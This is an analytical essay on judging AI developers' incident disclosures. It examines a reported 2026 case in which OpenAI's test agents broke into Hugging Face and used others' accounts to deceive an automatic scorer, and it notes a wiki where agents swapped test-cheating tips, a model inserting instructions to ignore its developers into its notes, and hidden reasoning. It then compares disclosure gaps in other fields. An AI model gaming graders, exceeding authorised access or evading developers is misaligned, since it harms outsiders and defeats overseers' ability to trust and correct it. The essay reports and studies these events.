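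Later accounts also partly contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into accepting them. In its own summary of 26 August, OpenAI mentions the scorer but still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". The difference matters for forecasts of propensity because a model that looks for an answer key is less worrying than one that works for days on deceiving the scorer.

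The number of outsiders affected grew too. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote of "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's accounts, including four in the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) appeared on 2 October, and its figure covers notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the four are accounts used in one incident and the more than 100 are organisations that OpenAI notified during a much broader review.

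OpenAI also wrote on 28 July that no model "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The 28 July statement was accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, but a reader worried about Astra would have wanted to know about the other break-in.

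### The terms of the outside inquiry

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data, and gave them more data each time. It also let them talk at some length with nine of its researchers.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it handled the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

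The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, and the company allowed them to publish 30. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

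Nolan quotes two critics of these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups such as METR depend on developers for access and want to stay "in the company's good graces". In November, METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

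The investigators partly concede Krueger's point. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They write in a footnote that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and call OpenAI's openness with its data an "excellent precedent". No law obliged OpenAI to cooperate, so without its consent there would probably have been no outside inquiry.

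How much the investigators' independence matters depends on the claim. The count of 700 attackers embarrasses OpenAI, so investigators who wanted to please the company would have had no reason to inflate it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July, so a forecaster can treat the count as a rough minimum. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The investigators were able to report that the prompt clearly told each agent to use only one intended flaw in its assigned target.

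Their account of what the agents were thinking deserves a little less trust. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They admit that it made errors, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The passages they checked by hand support their finding that agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined in anyway.

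The inquiry provides no evidence about what OpenAI's executives knew, because the investigators had agreed not to examine the company's response. The lack of any finding of a cover-up therefore does not count in OpenAI's favour.

### Concealment or ignorance

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the break-in at first. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 30% chance that the leaders already knew their models were responsible. If the forecaster also thought OpenAI had a 10% chance of making that inquiry if the leaders knew and a 60% chance if they didn't, the inquiry would lower the 30% estimate to about 7%. OpenAI is also unlikely to have invented the inquiry, because Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

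Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials it had found while investigating the 19 July alert. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised the two companies were investigating the same incident, and it announced its responsibility the next day. A company trying to hide its involvement would be unlikely to announce it so quickly.

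But some people at OpenAI had known about parts of the problem for weeks. The company says the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July, although the on-call staff had linked the 27 June alert to the message board. The claim is believable, since information often doesn't pass between teams, but it is also convenient for the leaders, and no outsider has checked it.

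Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for what OpenAI left out after 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later, saying the investigation was still under way. That was reasonable in the first week. But OpenAI left the May sighting and the June alert out of its public accounts for another month, and it must have found them fairly early in any review of its own alerts.

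The strongest evidence of concealment comes from a little-used German programming wiki. Over roughly two months, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there and swapped tips on cheating in tests. Outside researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. As Nolan reports the two statements, both could be true, because the employees accused executives rather than lawyers.

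OpenAI defended its silence by calling the wiki case similar to others it had disclosed and pointing out that the industry has no standard for such disclosures. But after the July breach, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but wouldn't give the date. If OpenAI filed it well before the Reuters story, it was telling its regulator more than it told the public.

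It helps to ask whether a company corrected itself before or after someone else forced it to. OpenAI published the June alert and the May sighting itself, though it had reason to expect that they would come out anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only under pressure. The evidence therefore favours ignorance as the explanation for the delay in July, and selective disclosure for much of what came later.

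On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. The company had taken a week to learn that its own agents had broken in, so its failure to find other cases gave forecasters weak evidence that there were none.

### What employees add

Employees can know things that neither the company's statements nor an outside inquiry covers. A forecaster weighing their accounts should ask whether they saw what they describe, what they gain from describing it, which of their colleagues did not talk, and whether the sources learned it independently.

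The two employees whose emails were reported on 29 September were well placed to know how OpenAI tested its models. Months before the breach, they wrote to top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, so hindsight could not have affected what they said. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. This reply is the most informative part of the story because it records a decision and the reason for it. The claim that OpenAI then added no new security measures is weaker because it depends on the workers' word in the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

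The main problem with the emails is selection. In a large company, somebody is probably warning about security at any given time, and reporters look for the warning after a disaster. If such emails precede 80% of serious breaches and appear in 50% of uneventful periods, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and they would raise a 20% forecast of a breach only to 29%. They are much better evidence that the monitoring was poor, because OpenAI later conceded this, writing in its technical report that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

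OpenAI's reply to the Times was general and, as reported, did not contradict the emails. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, the spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said that it had slowed some AI development and needed to improve faster.

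David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, criticized the company under his own name. By early October, he had resigned and published an essay about OpenAI. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says he called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Few people could know more than Robinson about how OpenAI turns test results into a published conclusion, so his specific claims about that process deserve considerable weight. "Broken" is a judgement that no forecaster can check. People who resign are also more critical on average than those who stay, and may want to justify leaving. But Robinson oversaw 12 reports in the culture he criticises, so his criticism also casts some doubt on his own work, which someone who only wanted to look good would avoid.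 His essay is a reason to trust OpenAI's system cards somewhat less, especially where a conclusion depends on judgement, but it is weak evidence about what a particular model can do.

Axios, relying on employees, reported on 26 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had seen tens of thousands of AI security incidents. An employee who has seen an incident log can report the total accurately, but the total depends almost entirely on what the company counts as an incident. The Hugging Face intrusion could be one incident, 700 or 70,000, depending on whether the company counts attacks, agents or messages. Among the six incidents it disclosed on 16 September, OpenAI counted as one incident an unreleased model's insertion of instructions to ignore its developers into its own notes, which OpenAI found in 27 places.

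OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after July, so it would have logged more incidents even if its models had behaved no worse. Sources who want tighter safety rules have a reason to quote the largest available total, and a company has a reason to publish only the cases it considers significant. A forecaster could use the total to estimate how often models misbehave in some way during testing. The number of organisations OpenAI notified is more relevant to a question about serious harm to outsiders.

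Along with the six disclosures, OpenAI introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag a case, and it promises to publish the simplest cases within six business days. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry has no explicit standards. If OpenAI follows the procedure, employees will have less reason to go to the press, and a leak about an unpublished incident will be stronger evidence that something has gone wrong.

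Mills had more than two dozen sources for her November report on the fears of "many employees" about unreleased models, but forecasters should not treat those sources as independent. They work in two companies and the community around them, read many of the same internal messages and have probably discussed the same incidents. If each source had a likelihood ratio of only 2, two dozen independent sources would have a combined ratio of almost 17 million, but if all of them were repeating one alarming presentation, the combined ratio would still be about 2.

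Their access also varied. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, but they may not have tested the models, and some were outside the companies. It's unclear what share of staff "many employees" represents, and people who are content with their employer's safety work seldom call a reporter. Some sources wanted companies to stop training new models, so they had a reason to stress the danger. But employees who talk without permission risk their jobs, and those with shares would lose money if investors got scared.

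The report is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, and some senior people have expressed similar fears under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead, for example, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The report is weaker evidence that the strongest models are impossible to control. Its technical claim that is easiest to check is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and OpenAI had already reported a milder version of this in Astra's system card. A forecaster who has already taken the card into account should raise their risk estimate only slightly because of the anonymous sources.

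### A rule for first accounts

When a developer first describes an incident, a forecaster should treat its figures for scale and number of victims as minimums, and allow that the earliest warning may have come before the date it gives. The developer's explanation of why its models acted as they did should be treated as a first guess. Facts that another party could contradict, such as the date on which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, deserve more trust from the start. The forecaster's estimate should leave room for much higher figures until someone outside the company has examined records that the company did not select. Even then, the forecaster should check which dates and questions the outside inquiry left out.

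On 22 July, for example, a forecaster might have asked, "Will OpenAI say by 31 August that its staff or monitoring tools had noticed related activity before 11 July?" Nothing in the first statement suggested that they had, so someone who thought it was complete might have answered 10%. Under this rule, 40% or 50% would have been more sensible, and the answer was yes.

One case can't establish how often first accounts understate an incident, or by how much. The Hugging Face intrusion is also well documented partly because it kept growing, and a first account that turns out to be right doesn't get a 91-page report to confirm it. The wiki and the notices to more than 100 organisations are also evidence of understatement, but they involve the same company and partly the same review, so they are hardly separate cases. First accounts can also overstate, as the early claims about Mythos's research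 did. The case therefore justifies raising an early estimate of an incident's size, but not by any fixed multiplier.

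## How far internal records and public statements differed in other fields

Nobody outside an AI developer has yet been able to compare all its internal records with what it told the public. Researchers have done something close to this for antidepressant drugs and, with patchier records, for the oil company ExxonMobil. A US Senate committee did it for the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. The picture the public got was too optimistic in the first two cases and too alarming in the third.

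### Antidepressant trials

To get US approval for a medicine, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to rely on, and state in advance how it will measure success. It later gives the FDA the raw data for its statisticians to check. The FDA's files therefore cover trials that doctors may never hear of. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial.

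| FDA's verdict on the trial | Article reports success | Article reports no success | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but a doctor who read all the articles would have seen positive results in 94% of them (48 of 51). Eleven articles presented a trial as a success when the FDA had not counted it as one. Nine of these left out the result on the measure chosen in advance, and the other two gave more prominence to a favorable result on another measure.

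Selective publication also made the drugs look more effective. In the FDA's data, patients on the drugs improved by an average of 0.31 standard deviations more than patients on a placebo. In the journals the figure was 0.41, or 32% higher, and the increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Every drug still beat the placebo, so readers were right that the drugs worked but overestimated how well.

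Forecasters usually have to guess likelihood ratios, but here they can be calculated from the counts in the table. A positive trial had a 97% chance of appearing in a journal as a success, and a negative or questionable trial had a 31% chance, so a favourable article had a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of the trial being positive. The ratio for a missing article was about 0.04, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were negative or questionable. A missing article was therefore much stronger evidence than a favourable one, but only for someone who knew that the trial existed.

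Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them. They also studied only the drugs' benefits, not their side effects, so the closest equivalent in AI is a developer's claim that its safeguards work, rather than a claim about what its model can do. Even the FDA files that outsiders received were incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* requested the agency's files on six antidepressants and found that key results were missing for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit.

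The gap later narrowed. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of the trials positive, and journals had reported all 15 of those accurately. They had also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with four of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. (The 2008 paper has three of 36.) Journals inflated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

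When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation fell to about zero. That figure probably understates the problem, because the FDA approves the doses that did well, and companies have little reason to hide those results. The eight trials without an accurate article all involved two of the four drugs, so a couple of companies' reporting practices could account for most of the remaining gap.

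Between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly before starting them, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

### ExxonMobil and climate change

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like newspaper editorials) that ran in The New York Times between 1989 and 2004. For each document, they recorded whether its writers acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused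 by humans.

Among documents whose writers took a position, 80% of the internal ones and 83% of the peer-reviewed ones acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

The 80% figure depends on an adjustment. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents dated up to 1990, or doubts about whether humans were responsible in documents dated up to 1995. Those were the years when the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion. The adjustment is sensible, but it has a large effect because nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990. Without it, 61% of them contain both acknowledgement and doubt, and only 17% contain acknowledgement alone. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon staff wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", yet estimated that doubling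 the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 °C.

Exxon's staff were unsure in private, as most climate scientists were at the time. The advertorials gave the public only the doubts, and kept doing so after scientists had resolved many of them. In 1995, Mobil helped write an internal primer that rejected climate sceptics' arguments. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". Exxon's communications plan from 1988 and 1989 aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions", which is good evidence that at least some of the slant was deliberate.

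In 2020, Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected in the same journal that the researchers had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), he added that Greenpeace, a campaign group hostile to the company, had "cherry-picked" the ones they examined. He also objected that the researchers had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's research, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of text analysis, who had criticised how the researchers classified documents.

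In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on human-caused warming, so a relevant sample was bound to be small. They also searched much more widely, as described in an addendum. Among 1,448 advertisements, they found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, and 72% of those expressed doubt, down from 81% in the first sample. Across all years the figure was 51%. They wrote that the new search reinforced their conclusion. It does confirm that there was a gap, but it also shows that the first sample made the gap look larger than it was.

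Supran and Oreskes argued that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both Exxon and Mobil. That may matter to a court, but Exxon's memos can't show what Mobil knew. A 1983 Mobil status report is better evidence of that. In it, Mobil staff described a possible warming of 3 to 6 °F and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

Supran and Oreskes replied to Neuendorf's criticism of how they classified documents by saying that ExxonMobil had paid for her review to defend itself in court, and that no journal had published it. Those are reasons to read her review sceptically, but they don't refute it. It is more reassuring that when the two separately classified the same 36 documents, they agreed on the overall position 89% of the time. They aren't neutral either. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for their 2017 study, and both have since given expert input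 to some of the lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies.

Oil company scientists' warming projections can be checked against later temperatures, without relying on anyone's reading of a text. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found 16 projections that company scientists had made or passed on between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observed warming was within the margin of error. By the simplest measure, 10 of the 16 were accurate (63%). The highest figure they report is 83%, which counts each graph or table as one projection. Wide margins make the test easier to pass, and the two graphs that failed under that count showed no margins of error.

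They also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The average was 67%. Their scores work out to an average of about 60% for projections in internal memos and 74% for those in published papers. The earliest memo, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero.

The company's scientists were thus at least as accurate in public as in private, but its newspaper advertorials differed from what they wrote. The scientists' projections also agreed closely with those of university and government scientists, so anyone who distrusted the advertorials in 1997 could have found a better estimate in a library without needing leaked documents.

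### Intelligence on Iraq

On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later they published an unclassified white paper on the same subject, a week before Congress voted to authorise war. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two in its 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*.

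The agencies made the public white paper sound more certain than the classified estimate, largely by deleting words. They introduced many conclusions in the estimate with "we judge" or "we assess", but often stated the same conclusions as facts in the white paper. In the estimate, they admitted that they had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile before guessing at its size. They left that admission out of the white paper but still gave a guess. They also added a suggestion that Iraq could use biological weapons against the US homeland, which the committee found inconsistent with the classified text.

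The white paper also left out some of the disagreement between agencies. It did not mention that Air Force intelligence doubted Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. It included the fact that some specialists disagreed with the view that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but not that the dissenters included the Department of Energy, which had much of the government's expertise on the subject. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

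Someone who read the classified estimate in 2002 would have known more about what the agencies thought but would still have been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons after the invasion. The committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. Analysts had started from a shared assumption that the weapons existed, and their claims about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one defector, whose story turned out to be false.

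To use invented figures, suppose the white paper would have made a reader 95% sure that Iraq had such stockpiles, and the classified estimate 85% sure. Correcting for the difference would have removed only 10 points of the reader's 95-point error, because the other 85 were in the classified estimate too. The dissents were the most valuable parts of the estimate, but a reader could learn from them only by taking a minority of agencies seriously.

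### What decided the direction of each gap

| Case | Who gained from the slant | Effect on the public text | Was the internal record right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Companies selling the drugs | Benefits looked larger | Largely |
| ExxonMobil | A company facing limits on fossil fuels | Danger looked more doubtful | Mostly |
| Iraq | Officials arguing for war | Danger looked more certain | No |

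In all three cases, the public text favoured the belief that would help its sponsors, so someone who knew only what each sponsor wanted could have guessed the direction of the distortion. This doesn't prove that every distortion was intentional. Journal editors may prefer positive results for reasons of their own, and the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements, though some of its Democratic members disputed that.

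The accuracy of the internal records seems to have depended on whether anyone could check them. The sponsors' interests did not predict it. The FDA had the raw data and a plan written before the results came in. Exxon's scientists worked with academics and published some of their models, and global temperatures eventually showed whether those models were right. The intelligence agencies had few people in Iraq, and UN weapons inspectors had been absent for nearly four years before the estimate.

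### How well the comparison carries over to AI

Whether an AI developer benefits from exaggerating or downplaying a danger depends on the danger, and so does the likely direction of the gap between its internal records and public statements. A launch post about cyber skill, which attracts customers, is more likely to omit caveats, as the white paper did. Forecasters should worry more about unreported tests when a statement concerns deception, because deception puts customers off.

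AI developers' internal records are also less settled than the FDA's, because developers set their own pass marks. When their tests can't answer a question and they rely on judgement, they are closer to the position of the analysts in 2002. A leaked assessment based on such judgement may be poor evidence about the model, even though it is good evidence of what the company believes.

Outsiders also lack the kind of library that newspaper readers could consult in 1997. Nobody even publishes a full list of the tests that developers have run on their unreleased models. The antidepressant data would support a strong conclusion from silence, but a forecaster can't draw that conclusion about AI developers without such a list.

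The biggest obstacle to generalising from these cases is that they became famous because the gaps were large. A company whose memos match its advertisements seldom attracts investigative journalists or a lawsuit. Suppose 5 companies in 100 have a large gap, and outsiders publish comparisons for 60% of those but only 2% of the rest. The public would then hear of three companies with a large gap and about two without one. Someone who generalised from those cases would conclude that about 60% of companies had a large gap, when only 5% did.

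The research itself shows signs that the best-known cases overstate the usual gap. Turner and colleagues note that similar studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety also found selective reporting, but less of it than in the well-known antidepressant trials. The ExxonMobil figure shrank when the researchers searched more widely. Supran and colleagues say they chose ExxonMobil partly because its research was so well documented and partly because it had actively attacked climate science, which makes it a poor guide to the average oil company. The antidepressant study suffers least from this problem because it covered all the relevant trials of each drug, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

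AI leaks can become famous without revealing a difference between internal records and public statements. The Mythos draft made headlines because it was secret, but it differed little from the announcement Anthropic published.

### What discount the cases justify

These three cases don't justify routinely adjusting AI developers' claims about danger up or down. In two of them, public statements made a product look better or less harmful than it was, and in the third they made a threat look worse, so an average of the three wouldn't describe any of them.

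A modest discount is reasonable for a favourable number that a developer chose to publish, such as the success rate of a new safeguard. Correcting for the inflation in the antidepressant journals cuts the published benefit by about 24% for the older drugs and 17% for the newer ones, or by nothing under the stricter rule on doses. If a developer reports that a new filter cut successful misuse by 40 percentage points, and gives no sign of what other tests it ran, a forecaster might start from 30 to 35 points. That guess is borrowed from another field, and the true inflation could be larger because no regulator holds a complete public record of developers' tests. An outside tester's result should replace the guess as soon as there is one.

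Forecasters need to allow separately for the chance that a leaked internal assessment is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, then reads a leaked memo that puts the chance at 80%. If the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the developer's tests were or weren't good enough to tell, and would ignore the memo if they weren't, the new estimate is 50%, halfway between the two.

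## Checking past danger claims against outcomes

A discount taken from drug trials is a temporary substitute for one based on AI developers' own record. That record is short, but forecasters can score it by comparing each claim with what happened next. The percentages in this scorecard are judgements, and readers who weigh the evidence differently should change them.

| Claim | Wording | What the developer gained | What bears on it | Verdict |
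|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" | Publicity, a reputation for care | Full release nine months later; little sign of misuse | Too cautious about this model (80%) |
| Anthropic on a spying campaign, 13 November 2025 | "the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention" | Looked vigilant, and its model looked capable | No technical traces published with the report; similar attacks in 2026 | It happened (90%); it was as autonomous as described (60%) |
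| Anthropic on Mythos Preview's skill, 7 April 2026 | "a leap in these cyber skills" | Sales to defenders, attention from investors | Government tests, benchmarks, maintainers' reports | True of writing exploits (95%); true of finding flaws (60%) |
| Anthropic on rival models, May 2026 | "step-change over previous frontier models" | The same | A rival came close within weeks | True of exploits in April (85%); out of date by September |
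| Anthropic on flaws found, 7 April 2026 | "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" | The same | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 by late May | True (85%), though the model's severity ratings ran high |
| Anthropic on the fallout, 7 April 2026 | "could be severe" | The same | Known exploitation rose slowly | Too early and too vague to score |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview speeding up AI research, 7 April 2026 | Below the threshold, "with less confidence than for any prior model" | An easier launch | In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold | Revised upward; probably right about this model (75%) |
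| OpenAI on Astra, 1 September 2026 | "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold" | Sales to defenders, at the price of stronger safeguards | A government test in December | Probably true (80%) |

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English. It published a small version but held back the full one because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Journalists shortened this to "too dangerous to release". Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and stopping other scientists from checking the work.

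OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University also published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model itself on 5 November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The model could write believable text, as OpenAI had feared. People in a Cornell survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers, so its failure to find misuse was fairly weak evidence that there was none.

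The delay might explain the calm before November 2019, but it doesn't explain the calm afterwards well, since anyone could then download the model. The general worry came true later, with much stronger models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its services, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so.

In a March 2025 document on its approach to safety, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a model with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, objected publicly. He said that releasing GPT-2 in stages and sharing lessons at each stage was entirely consistent with the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommended. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but denied that this made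 the caution disproportionate given what people knew in 2019.

Brundage is right that an unlikely bad outcome can still be worth guarding against. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 10%, the lack of misuse would hardly count against that estimate. OpenAI gave no figure, so nobody can say how wrong it was. It also had a reason in 2025 to describe its earlier caution as excessive, because it was releasing models quickly and critics wanted it to slow down. Forecasters should therefore score the original text of a claim, not the developer's later account of it.

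### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

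Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, which other defenders could have used to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get a model to do things that everyone else struggled to make it do. Anthropic first announced that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

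Some of the report went against Anthropic's interest. The company admitted that criminals or spies had got past its safeguards, and that Claude had invented login details and presented public information as secret.

Later events make the campaign more plausible but don't confirm it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, treats Anthropic's report as a milestone. It also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. In September, Anthropic described more attackers who had used Claude for reconnaissance, break-ins and theft, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026). Because that account also came from Anthropic, it doesn't independently support the first one.

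The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks it saw in the first half of 2026 "still augmented existing tradecraft" and did not run autonomously. If Anthropic's description was accurate, the 2025 campaign was unusual, and few attackers had copied it by the following summer. The 80% to 90% figure is the hardest part to check, because it depends on how Anthropic divided up the campaign's work, and nobody else has the logs.

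### Was the Mythos ability real?

Outsiders have tested Claude Mythos much more thoroughly. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network, partly because the simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms.

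Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch found much less evidence of a jump in discovering new ones.

The number of flaws that companies found rose sharply. Mozilla fixed 271 in one Firefox release after testing an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic wrote that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. In June, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations, over three times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. But Anthropic had offered up to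 $100 million in credits for this work, and an older model might also have found many of the flaws with that much spending.

The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much less impressive. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), written by curl's founder, describes a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the program. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so there were fewer easy flaws left to find. His result is good evidence against Mythos having a huge lead in finding flaws, but it has little bearing on exploit development, which he didn't test.

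In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 more reports. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* records that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Following the advice in one report would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

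Anthropic's account has weakened most on severity. In April, the experts Anthropic hired had mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and upheld that rating for 62%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

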